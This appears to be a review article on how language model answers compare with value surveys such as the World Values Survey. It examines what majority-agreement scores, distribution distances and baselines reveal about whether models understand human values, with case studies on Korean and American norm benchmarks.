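# Language models and majority survey values: what near-ceiling agreement does and does not show

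## Value surveys, majority answers and three explanations of high agreement

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. Developers then tune them to follow instructions and answer questions. Since the early 2020s, researchers have compared these models' answers with people's answers to surveys about religion, family, politics and everyday conduct. Some of the matches are very close. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate how appropriate Americans find various everyday behaviours. Its estimates were closer to the average ratings than were the personal ratings of any of the 555 people surveyed.

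A model that produces such a result may have learned what Americans value and why, which groups have a reputation for which views, or simply what most people say. Strimling and colleagues themselves distinguish the skill of estimating a collective judgement from "genuine, human-like social understanding". Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what a survey percentage is, how much people in one country disagree, and exactly what the researchers told the model to do.

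### How value surveys work

A value survey asks a representative sample of a population the same questions, with the same fixed answer options. The studies of language models rely mostly on three such surveys.

The World Values Survey is an international survey series covering more than 120 countries with over 94% of the world's population, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024), who built the dataset *WORLDVALUESBENCH* from that wave, count 94,728 respondents in 64 countries or territories. Everyone got the same 290 questions. Of these, 259 cover topics such as social norms, trust and economic values, and the rest cover personal details such as age, sex, religion and income.

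The European Social Survey has run since 2002 and covers people aged 15 and over in private households. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that its eleventh round, in 2023 and 2024, reached 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Twenty-one of the survey's questions describe a fictional person who cares about something, and respondents say how much that person is like them. The third source is the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of American adults that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveys in numbered waves. Studies of language models often get its data from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues compiled in 2023.

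Sampling methods vary, even within one survey. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* reports that in the sixth round of the European Social Survey, some countries sampled people in a single step, others sampled areas first and then people within them, and Norway used different designs for different regions. Sampling areas first reduces travel, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so a thousand clustered interviews usually provide less information than a thousand scattered ones.

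The answer options have numerical codes, e.g. from 1 for "very important" to 4 for "not at all important". A respondent whose view fits none of the options has to pick the nearest one or decline to answer, and analysts commonly treat "don't know" and "no answer" as missing data.

Survey organisations then weight the answers to match the population. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, 600 of them women, in a country where women make up half of the population. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men say yes, the raw share is 62%. Counting each woman as 0.83 of a person and each man as 1.25 restores the balance, and the share falls to 60%. Such weights can correct imbalances in traits that the survey organisation can check against population statistics, but not a difference in outlook between the women who agreed to an interview and those who refused. Researchers who pool countries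 must also decide whether to weight by population size. Wightman and colleagues did not, because the respondents of a few large countries would then have dominated their results.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) explains that in its data, a reported 62% for an option means that 62% of the group's substantive answers, after weighting, went to that option. People who gave no substantive answer are excluded. If they made up a fifth of the sample, the 62% amounts to just under half of everyone interviewed. The figure also doesn't describe each citizen, since it may include nearly all of the old and few of the young.

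A question's response distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option. The majority answer is the most common choice, even when no option passes half. Majority agreement is the share of questions on which a model gives the majority answer. It is near-ceiling when it is so close to the highest possible score that the measure can hardly show further improvement.

Comparing countries also requires assuming that a question means the same thing everywhere, which is doubtful for some of this material. Wightman and colleagues cite a warning by Alemán and Woods (2016) that the World Values Survey's value scales support meaningful comparison only among advanced post-industrial democracies.

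### Disagreement inside countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found that people in the same country do not mostly agree on values, which limits how well a national majority answer represents them. They used three datasets that measured values in different ways, covering students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359), and the World Values Survey in 62 countries (84,887). Values varied much more among people within a country than between countries. Across countries, there was more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most, and values related to autonomy, relatedness and competence ranked high everywhere. Only conformity values fit the view of culture as a system of shared meanings. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two artefacts, people rating themselves relative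 to their compatriots and differences in how people use rating scales.

In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend the nation as a unit of analysis. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so researchers shouldn't look for it in differences between individuals. They compare national culture to a gravitational field that keeps individuals and their subcultures in orbit around a central tendency. When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groups added a negligible amount.

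These findings are compatible. Statisticians split the variance of an answer into a part between countries and a part within them. Suppose these parts are 15% and 85% of the total, and individual answers are then replaced by the averages of towns with 100 respondents each. If the people of a town are like a random draw from their nation, the within-country part shrinks a hundredfold, from 85 to 0.85, while the between-country part stays at 15. The nation now accounts for 15/15.85 of the variance, or about 95%, although no individual's answer has changed. Akaliyski and colleagues call this the "miracle of aggregation". They regard what it removes as noise and arbitrary variation, which is reasonable if the object of study is a nation. But for a model that advises individuals or stands in for survey respondents, most of the variation it needs to capture is within countries.

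The share of variance explained by country also depends on the topic. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, published in 2025, used answers from 147,260 people in 88 countries. It found that religious values, sexuality and beliefs about out-groups vary a good deal with culture, while economic values and views of science vary much less. Even for sexuality, the most variable domain, country accounted for only about 31% of the variance in the World Values Survey data.

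Wightman and colleagues scored how closely the answers of ten commercial models matched those of each European respondent. Country alone explained about as much of the variation in these scores as 15 socio-demographic traits together, and country and traits combined explained substantially more than either. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated Europeans, which a comparison with national averages alone would not show.

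### Three tasks

Suppose 62% of a population says yes to a yes-or-no survey question. In an estimation task, the model is asked for the population's average answer or the share who give each answer, so "62%" is correct. In an own-answer task, the model answers the survey question with no assigned identity. If it always says yes, it gives the majority answer but makes no claim about the population that could be right or wrong. In a role-play task, researchers tell the model to answer as a person described by traits such as age, sex and party (a persona). They repeat this for many personas and treat the answers, called a silicon sample, as if they came from real respondents. If a thousand simulated respondents all say yes, each answer is plausible on its own, but the sample overstates the share who say yes by 38 percentage points.

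A good result on one task therefore does not establish a good result on another, and experiments confirm that results differ between tasks. Wedgwood and colleagues put the same 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, for 13 combinations of country and language, and measured how far each reply lay from the human response distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's average distance was about 0.34 with the plain English question, 0.31 when it had to answer as a person from the country, and 0.27 when it had to predict how such a person would answer. A single reply can never reach zero distance from a divided population, so the differences matter more here than the levels. Prediction also gave smaller distances than role-play for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but the two were practically the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

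In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared two ways of getting a group's opinions from the same model. In one, the model wrote out the opinions as a list of percentages. In the other, it answered as a typical member of the group, and they recorded the probability it assigned to each option letter. The two methods gave different top options on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three open models. A model may therefore describe a group's majority correctly but choose a different answer when speaking as a member of that group.

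*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) measures the loss using GPT-4o and 100 Pew questions. Its measure is the distribution gap, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Asking once for the population's shares gave a gap of 0.22, while pooling the replies of 100 personas gave 0.46. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already named this shortfall the "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

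*BehaviorBench* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that models that simulate a population well also tend to describe it well, so a model's rank on one task is a fair indication of its rank on the other. Most general-purpose models were still more accurate when describing, while models built to imitate human behaviour tended to do better when simulating.

### Three explanations

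Value understanding means knowing what people value, why they value it, and how it applies to new cases, not just recalling common answers. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, describes values as internalised structures that guide choices by giving people a sense of right and wrong and of priorities. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, distinguishes ten types of values by their goals and relates them through the conflicts and compatibilities that people experience in pursuing them. For instance, a taste for novelty tends to conflict with a strong attachment to tradition. Someone who understands a person's values can infer that person's likely answers to other questions from a few they have given.

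Stereotype matching means answering from a group label while overstating or misplacing what the label predicts. It can produce high majority agreement, since guessing that respondents in a religious country are devout will be right for most of them. In the experiment by Wedgwood and colleagues, naming the country helped mainly on religiosity, gender roles and attitudes to work and material security, and much less on democracy and trust in institutions. We would expect this pattern from a model that draws on familiar images of countries, but it is weak evidence of stereotype matching because countries really do differ a lot on religion.

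Majority mimicry means giving the most common opinion as if it were the only one. As a baseline, Zhao and colleagues used a rule that always returns a demographic group's most frequent answer. The two smallest of their four models came no closer to the human response distributions than this rule did. A model could mimic the majority by recalling answers from its training text, and Wightman and colleagues consider it highly likely that current models have memorised the questions and results of the World Values Survey.

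All three explanations predict high agreement on familiar questions with a clear national majority. Their predictions differ on, among other things, subgroups (people who share a trait such as age or religion) and within-group spread (how much people with the same traits differ in their answers).

| | Value understanding | Stereotype matching | Majority mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | Agreement holds up | Holds where the group has a familiar image | Drops where no common answer is there to copy |
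| Subgroups | Differences of about the right size and direction | Differences too large or in the wrong place | Differences too small |
| Within-group spread | Close to the measured spread | Too little, as the label settles the answer | Almost none |
| Links between answers | As in real respondents | Too tight, all following from the label | Weak, as each answer is the most common one for its question |
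| Behaviour | Can tell what people will do when their values conflict | Expects people to act as their group's image suggests | Knows the usual opinion but not what people do with it |

These are tendencies, and a prediction can fail for another reason. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to reply "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time, and it replied "A" in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the same distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. So if a model's answers vary too little in a role-play task, the cause may be how it produces single replies rather than ignorance of human disagreement.

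The three explanations can also all be true of the same model. It might understand why Americans object to shouting in church, rely on a national image when asked about Egypt, and repeat the most common view when asked for its own. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), by members of the team behind the American result, shows something like this mixture. Four newer models estimated norms in 90 societies. On average, the estimated differences between societies were less than half the measured size, a pattern called compression, which mimicry predicts. Yet the models identified fairly well which societies disapprove more of kissing and flirting, though they mostly could not do so for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues leave open whether the models lacked the knowledge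 or the prompts failed to bring it out.

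## What a majority-agreement score measures and what it leaves out

Suppose ten yes-or-no questions about values have majorities of 95, 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 65, 60, 55 and 52%. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 100% on majority agreement. But it agrees with a randomly chosen person only 72.7% of the time, which is the average of the ten majorities.

Two randomly chosen people agree with each other even less often. If 80% of people say yes to a question, both say yes with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both say no with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. Averaged over the ten questions, they agree 64.3% of the time. The model sides with the majority on all ten, so it looks more typical than a typical person. If people's answers to the ten questions were unrelated, only about 3% of people would do the same.

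The dissenters could also be the same people each time. On eight of the ten questions, at least 15% of people reject the majority answer, so every member of a religious minority that makes up 12% of the population could be among them. The model would then score 100% while agreeing with that minority on at most two of the ten questions.

### Six scores

Let pₖ be the share of people who choose option k, and qₖ the share that the model gives to that option, either by estimating it or by answering many times. A model that always picks the same option has a q of 1 for that option and 0 for the others. The common scores are then:

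- Majority agreement: matches with the majority answer / number of questions.
- Error against the mean: |Σ k·pₖ − Σ k·qₖ|, the difference between the people's average answer and the model's, with the options numbered in order. Some researchers square it.
- Distribution gap: ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* averages this over groups and questions.
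- Wasserstein distance, or earth-mover's distance: Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, where Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares choosing option k or a lower one. It counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move. If everyone answers 4, a model that answers 5 is one step away and a model that answers 1 is three steps away, though both have a distribution gap of 100 points.
- Jensen-Shannon distance: the square root of ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ), where mₖ is the average of pₖ and qₖ. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Without the square root it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
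- Correlation across questions: Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²), where xᵢ is the people's average answer to question i (or the share saying yes), yᵢ is the model's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all questions.

The table applies some of these to three imaginary models that answer the ten questions many times. For the correlation, it assumes that the majority says no to every second question.

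| Model | Majority agreement | Agreement with a random person | Mean distribution gap | Mean Jensen-Shannon distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 100% | 72.7% | 27.3 points | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Says yes and no at the true rates | 72.7% | 64.3% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Says yes half of the time | 50% | 50% | 22.7 points | 0.21 | undefined |

The first model scores far higher than the others on majority agreement but ranks last on the distribution gap, behind a model that answers every question by coin toss.

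Majority agreement does not measure how many people dissent, since a majority of 52% counts the same as one of 95%. Correlation measures dissent poorly. The first model never gives a minority answer and still has a correlation of 0.85, and a model that estimated every share at halfway between the truth and 50% would have a perfect correlation but be wrong by 11 points on average. The distribution gap, the Wasserstein distance and the Jensen-Shannon distance can all measure dissent if the model estimates shares or answers each question many times. A model that gives one fixed answer per question could not get its average distribution gap below 27.3 points on these questions.

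A model could reproduce a national split of 88 to 12 exactly, for a gap of zero, and still attribute the dissenting 12% to the wrong people. These scores also treat each question separately, so they don't measure how a person's answers to different questions are related.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) scores separately how well a model identifies which questions divide people and how well it estimates the size of the split. For a yes-or-no judgement, it measures human disagreement by the variance, p(1 − p), which is 0.05 when 95% of people give the same answer and 0.25 when 52% do. It then checks whether the model's variance rises and falls with the human variance, and whether the model's shares match the human shares. A model can do well on the first check while understating disagreement on every question.

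### When the average is nobody's view

With two options, the average answer determines the whole distribution. If yes is 1 and no is 0, an average of 0.8 means that 80% said yes. With more options, different distributions can have the same average. If half of the people answer 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the other half answer 5, the average is 3. A model that answers 3 matches that average exactly, even though no respondent gave that answer.

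| Model's answers | Error against the mean | Distribution gap | Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 100 points | 2 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 50 points | 2 | 0.56 |
| Each option equally often | 0 | 60 points | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Half 1, half 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores agree on the last model but on little else. Always answering 1 has the largest error against the mean, but it scores better than spreading the answers evenly on two of the other measures. The Wasserstein distance doesn't distinguish a model that takes one side from a model that takes neither. Which of these errors is worse depends on how the answers will be used.

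Such conflicts also occur with real models. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small open models 143 World Values Survey questions in three languages, varying the prompt style and the method of generating answers. Across these set-ups, the squared error against national averages correlated at only 0.47 with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is related to the Jensen-Shannon measure. For one model, Llama 3, the correlation was 0.28. A researcher who picked the other score could easily have reached a different conclusion about which set-up came closest to human opinion. Of the 25 earlier studies Libovický lists, five report accuracy and only four use a distance between whole distributions.

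Reporting several scores together can show what kind of error a model makes. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports separate scores for the mean, the spread and the whole distribution. The study compared GPT-4o-mini with a survey of about 60,000 Americans on 84 political questions. When the model answered twenty times as a member of a group, the standard deviation of its answers averaged 0.42 less than that of the human answers. When it directly estimated the share of the group giving each answer, the standard deviation was 0.04 too large. The first method made groups look much too uniform, which the error in the mean alone would not have shown.

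### Benchmarks with the majority built in

Some benchmarks score models on agreement with the majority answer, sometimes against their makers' intentions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) built *KorNAT* to measure "national alignment" with South Korea, covering both common knowledge and social values. For the values part, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo draft questions on topics from Korean news and reports on social conflicts, then paid workers to revise them. One question is whether the army should respond if North Korea launches another ballistic missile. The 4,000 questions received an average of 219 answers each from a pool of 6,174 Koreans, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

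Lee and colleagues warn that a single majority label may throw away valuable information about the other answers. They therefore score each of a model's answers by the share of respondents who chose it. If 40% of people agree with a statement and the model also agrees, the model scores 0.40 on that question.

This rule takes account of how large the majority is, but a model still scores highest by picking the most common answer every time. Its expected score is Σ pₖqₖ, an average of the human shares weighted by how often the model picks each option, and that average can't exceed the largest share. In the ten-question example, a model that copies the Korean majority would get 0.727, while a model that answers at exactly the true Korean rates would get 0.643.

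The highest possible score on the real data is 0.450, because only 17.4% of the questions had a majority for one of the five options. Lee and colleagues therefore added two variants. One merges the two degrees of agreement and the two degrees of disagreement, which raises the share of questions with a majority to 70.8% and the highest possible score to 0.626. This variant doesn't distinguish strong opinions from mild ones.

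The other variant keeps the five options, but when neither the merged agreement nor the merged disagreement exceeds 50%, it sets the target to "neutral", as if every respondent had chosen it. If 48% of people agree and 48% disagree, a model gets full marks for answering "neutral", which only 4% chose. This rule applies to roughly three in ten questions, even though "neutral" was the most common answer to only 20 of the 4,000.

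Some models rank very differently depending on the variant. Google's PaLM-2 had the highest scores of the seven models on the original measure (0.331) and the merged one (0.532), but the second lowest on the neutral one (0.302). HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, had the second lowest score on the original measure (0.253) and the highest on the neutral one (0.414), where it was the only model to beat a rule that always answers "neutral" (0.388). Whether PaLM-2 or HyperCLOVA X is better aligned with Korea depends on whether taking a side on a divisive question counts as an error.

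To check their measure, Lee and colleagues showed people the answers and reasoning of PaLM-2 and the low-scoring Llama-2 on 100 questions. On 94 of the questions, more than half of the 107 people asked said PaLM-2's output was closer to their own opinion. This is decent evidence that the score tracks what most Koreans endorse. However, this check also counts majorities, so it doesn't show how well either model served the people who disagreed.

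Later users of a benchmark may also claim more for it than its scoring supports. *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2* (2024), a public ranking of Korean-language models, adopted the values questions as a test of models' "understanding of social norms and values", but a lookup table with the most common answer to each question would get the top score.

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) more directly treat the majority answer as correct. They wanted models to predict how values change, and divided World Values Survey respondents into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups by sex, age, education and income. Each group's "representative answer" to a question is the option most of its members chose. A model must match it exactly on single-choice questions but gets partial credit for near misses on questions with a numerical scale.

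Splitting the population this way can show differences between groups that a single national majority hides. But it still hides all disagreement within a group, and it distorts the measurement of change. For a yes-or-no question, a shift from 52% to 48% in favour counts as a complete reversal, while a fall from 95% to 55% counts as no change. Pi and colleagues conclude that American groups are more volatile than Chinese ones. This may be true, but a country whose groups are more evenly divided would look more volatile on this measure even if opinion moved equally far in both countries.

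### The case for one right answer

Machine learning researchers have long used majority answers as targets. They usually have several people label each text or image and keep the most common label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes this practice as assuming that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise, which aggregation removes. The main arguments for doing the same with values are that a majority answer is a clear standard, is less noisy than individual answers, and is a sensible default when a model has to give one answer.

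Anyone can check whether a model met this standard, but the majority label is least reliable on close questions, where it also leaves out the most people. With a random sample of 219 people, the average number of answers per question in the Korean survey, the minority side would come out ahead on the 52% question about 28% of the time. Repeating the survey could therefore turn a model's right answer into a wrong one, even though the estimated share would usually move by only a few points.

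Some evidence supports the argument from noise. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people labelled each text, and the majority label was the one at least two chose. Models generally agreed more with this label than with the individual coders. Pooling the models' votes similarly raised their agreement with individual people. Part of the disagreement between models and humans thus seems to be individual variation, which voting on either side reduces. But the paper cautions that more agreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy, because a vote can override a defensible minority reading.

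Whether voting helps depends on where the disagreement comes from. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences in what people believe is correct from inconsistency in how they express their beliefs. Voting is a good remedy for inconsistency, but surveys about values are meant to measure the differences in belief.

The Korean data give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement is real. Lee and colleagues asked respondents reworded versions of the same question about university entrance exams. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. People's agreement with themselves was 0.654, while their agreement with each other across the survey was 0.127, or 0.262 with the merged options. The first figure overstates respondents' consistency, because Lee and colleagues had already discarded the least consistent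 ones and it covers a single topic. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that most of the disagreement was real. More data wouldn't remove it either. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings.

The third argument is the strongest. If a model knows nothing about the person it is talking to and must give one answer, the most common answer is the most likely to match that person's view. In the ten-question example, it matches 72.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% if the model gives each answer at its true rate in the population. This argument assumes that all mismatches are equally bad. If missing by four points on a scale is worse than missing by one, the median or the mean may be a better choice, although in the polarised case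 the mean is the answer that nobody gave.

It also matters whose views the default fails to match. A default that suits the average user best could still be wrong for the 12% minority on eight questions out of ten. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained and evaluated on aggregated labels may reproduce a majority perspective. A sensible default also reveals little about what a model has learned about the range of opinion. A model that answers yes because it has learned that the split is 52 to 48 would get the same score as one that answers yes because its training data contained only that side.

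### What a score needs beside it

A score means little without a baseline, which is the score a simple rule would get without the ability being tested. The simplest baseline is a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well models simulate human behaviour, reports a model's distribution gap as an improvement over this guess. It divides the model's gap by the guess's average gap and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1 and a model that does only as well as guessing scores 0. In the ten-question example, the model with 100% majority agreement would score about −0.2.

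Beating a uniform guess is usually easy, so claims about particular groups need a harder baseline, one that predicts the national distribution for every group. In the Korean survey, men's and women's answers were each within about 0.06 of the overall distribution on the Hellinger distance, another measure that runs from 0 to 1. A model could therefore closely match Korean women's answers without capturing any of the ways they differ from men's. Age groups differed more, with a distance of 0.19 between people in their twenties and people over 60, so the national baseline would be easier to beat for age groups.

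Differences between countries provide a similar point of comparison. Using squared error against the mean, Libovický found a difference of 0.009 between the United States and Britain, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The best set-up of any model differed from the American averages by 0.022. The Western countries in the comparison differed from each other by 0.009 to 0.024, so another Western country's averages might have matched the American ones as closely as the model did.

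A demographic lookup, which returns a group's most common answer, is the natural baseline for predicting individual answers. It is like the rule that Zhao and colleagues used. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) built a lookup from half of their survey data and tested it on people from the other half. On 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries, it correctly predicted 38.8% of individual answers. Four models from Anthropic and Meta correctly predicted 17.0% to 24.9% when they had to give one answer for a person with stated traits. On ten questions from the U.S. General Social Survey, the lookup correctly predicted 58.9%, and the best model tied with it.

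A score of 59% is close to the best that demographic traits allow, and 25% is well below it. Without the lookup for comparison, the first might seem mediocre and the second terrible. A model that doesn't beat the lookup hasn't been shown to capture anything about individuals beyond the usual answer of people like them. Yet when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each option and pooled the results, the models came close to the American distribution, with Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.011 to 0.023. A model can therefore fit the whole population well without adding any information about its members.

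A study of change over time should compare its results with a baseline that assumes no change. Pi and colleagues gave their trained models each group's answer from the previous survey wave and asked them to predict the next one. Their best result for American groups, on questions that also appeared in training, was 80.2%, compared with 54.1% for the same model without training or past answers. Their main comparisons don't include a rule that repeats the previous answer. Such a rule would do about as well if 80% of the groups' majority answers stayed the same between waves, and Pi and colleagues suggest that some values were fairly stable.

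Baselines can also show that a score is weak. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished 2010 experiment in which 52 young Koreans chose between three brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions. One baseline assigned everyone the most popular brand for each promotion, which by design gave it a perfect correlation with the human pattern. But on a Jensen-Shannon measure, it was further from the human choices (0.216) than a baseline that gave all three brands equal shares (0.109) or one that used the overall shares for every promotion (0.074).

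When the question was how many packs people would buy, the overall distribution again beat all ten models, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.64 against 1.47 for the best model. This is a small study of shopping, and the promotions changed people's answers only modestly, which favours a rule that ignores promotions. But it shows, with real answers, that a predictor can identify the most common answer every time and still predict the distribution of answers worse than a uniform guess would.

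Finally, a total score depends on which questions are included. Adding ten questions with majorities of 98%, such as whether family is important, to the original ten raises the majority-copying model's agreement with a random person from 72.7% to 85.4% and lowers its mean distribution gap from 27.3 to 14.7 points, though its answers to the contested questions don't change. Easy questions can also inflate majority agreement. A model that knows the majority answer to the five clearest of the original questions and guesses on the rest would score 75% on average. Adding the ten easy questions would raise that to 87.5%.

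Models tend to agree less with the majority where people agree less with each other, so the share of near-consensus questions can determine whether a result looks near-ceiling. Reporting scores separately for different levels of human agreement avoids this problem. It also prevents misleading comparisons between benchmarks. For example, an average agreement of 0.45 with respondents is the best possible result on the original Korean measure but would be worse than random guessing on the ten yes-or-no questions.

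## Models asked to estimate what people think

The closest matches between models and surveys come from estimation tasks, partly because of the format itself. Gong and colleagues compared estimation with role-play on US policy questions and found that the estimates were closer to the survey for 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. Estimation tasks are therefore a good way to check whether a model has learned what people value.

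### Everyday norms in the United States

Strimling and colleagues used a survey that extends a 1974 design by psychologists. It combines 37 everyday behaviours, such as crying, chewing gum and bringing a dog, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans from an online panel each rated a random 50 of them, from 0 for "extremely inappropriate" to 9 for "extremely appropriate". The organisers aimed for balance in gender, age, education and political ideology.

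Strimling and colleagues asked each model to estimate, to two decimals, the average rating that US respondents would give each scenario. They repeated each question five times and averaged the replies. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three newer models that August. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variance in the average ratings (R² = 0.89). The table shows how far each model was from the survey averages, and how many participants' own ratings were further away. The last column uses estimates rounded to whole numbers, the only answers participants could give.

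| Model | Average error (points) | Participants with a larger error | Same, with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest R², at 0.91. Its estimates tracked the differences between scenarios slightly better than GPT-4.5's did, but their average error was larger. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest R², at 0.82, and its estimates clustered at a few values, such as 4.25 and 6.75.

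The models also made some of the same mistakes. Participants rated reading in church 6.4 on average. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, Claude Sonnet 4 was 4.1 points too low and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.5 points too low, although GPT-5 was 1.6 points too high. Strimling and colleagues suspect that participants thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a solitary activity that could disturb a service. All four models overestimated the rating for kissing at the movies, by 1.5 to 3.0 points, and underestimated the rating for mumbling there, by 2.1 to 3.0 points. A possible explanation for the mumbling result is that people generally disapprove of mumbling but consider it the polite way to talk in a cinema. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that these interpretations are speculative. If they are right, the models have learned a behaviour's usual reputation better than the reasons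 it is or isn't a problem in a particular place, which is evidence against value understanding.

Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. Because every model's estimates were compared with the same survey averages, noise in those averages would produce some correlation, but only about 0.1 given their typical standard error of 0.32. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the models, and averaging several models' estimates would not remove the errors they share.

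### What it means to beat every participant

The participants rated how appropriate each behaviour was, without trying to match the average rating. So someone who knew every average exactly but had unusual opinions would still have scored badly.

A standard error of 0.32 on about 40 ratings implies that individual ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If ratings are normally distributed around the mean with standard deviation σ, their average distance from it is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, which is 1.6 points for σ = 2. Averaging over 50 scenarios reduces the effect of luck. If all participants were equally typical, their average errors would have a standard deviation of only 0.17 around 1.6, and the smallest of the 555 would be about 1.1. All four models had smaller errors than that. Participants differ in how typical they are, which is presumably why 2% of them had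 smaller errors than Claude Sonnet 4.

Comparing a model with a small poll is more informative than comparing it with a single person. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people rating. Under the same assumptions, and allowing for noise in the survey averages, GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 matches that of averaging ratings from about six Americans per scenario. Claude Sonnet 4's error of 0.87 corresponds to about four. This ability is useful, since doing the same with people would take several thousand ratings, but it sounds much less dramatic than outperforming every human.

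Strimling and colleagues anticipate the objection that the models and the participants did different tasks. They argue that people rating appropriateness are reporting what they take the shared norm to be more than their own taste, so the participants were also estimating a common standard. This is fairly convincing for some scenarios, since someone who dislikes dogs can still rate bringing one to the park as perfectly appropriate. It is less convincing for cursing in a bar or kissing in the park, where people may disagree about the standard itself and know that they do.

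Even a participant who was reporting the shared norm had no reason to report the average rating. If nearly everyone thinks that fighting in church is completely unacceptable, the natural answer is 0. But the average is above 0 if even a few people answer differently, and a model that estimates 0.4 gets a better score than the people who correctly reported the norm.

A fairer test gives people and models the same questions. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) did this with 2,046 people, 35 models and 4,407 short statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". For each statement, people and models answered whether they agreed and whether most other people would. Each respondent's score combines how often they sided with the majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's answer.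 Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than only 64.5% of people.

This result doesn't refute the American one. Most of the 35 models are several generations old, many of the statements are aphorisms, and the score combines estimation with a task that asks for one's own answer. But it shows that a model's apparent advantage over people can depend heavily on the task the people were given.

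People would not necessarily do better than models in a fair comparison, though, because they can misjudge each other's views. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) draws on a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people believed that only 43% were. A model that had only learned the published poll results would answer a question like that more accurately than most people.

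### The same task in 90 societies

The American study can't show whether a model's estimates reflect anything specific to Americans. Eriksson and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in 10 situations) on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating of every scenario in every society.

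Within a society, the estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the model. But a model could get a high correlation by giving the same estimates for every society, because some judgments are widely shared. In many societies, for example, people find laughing more acceptable at a party than at a funeral.

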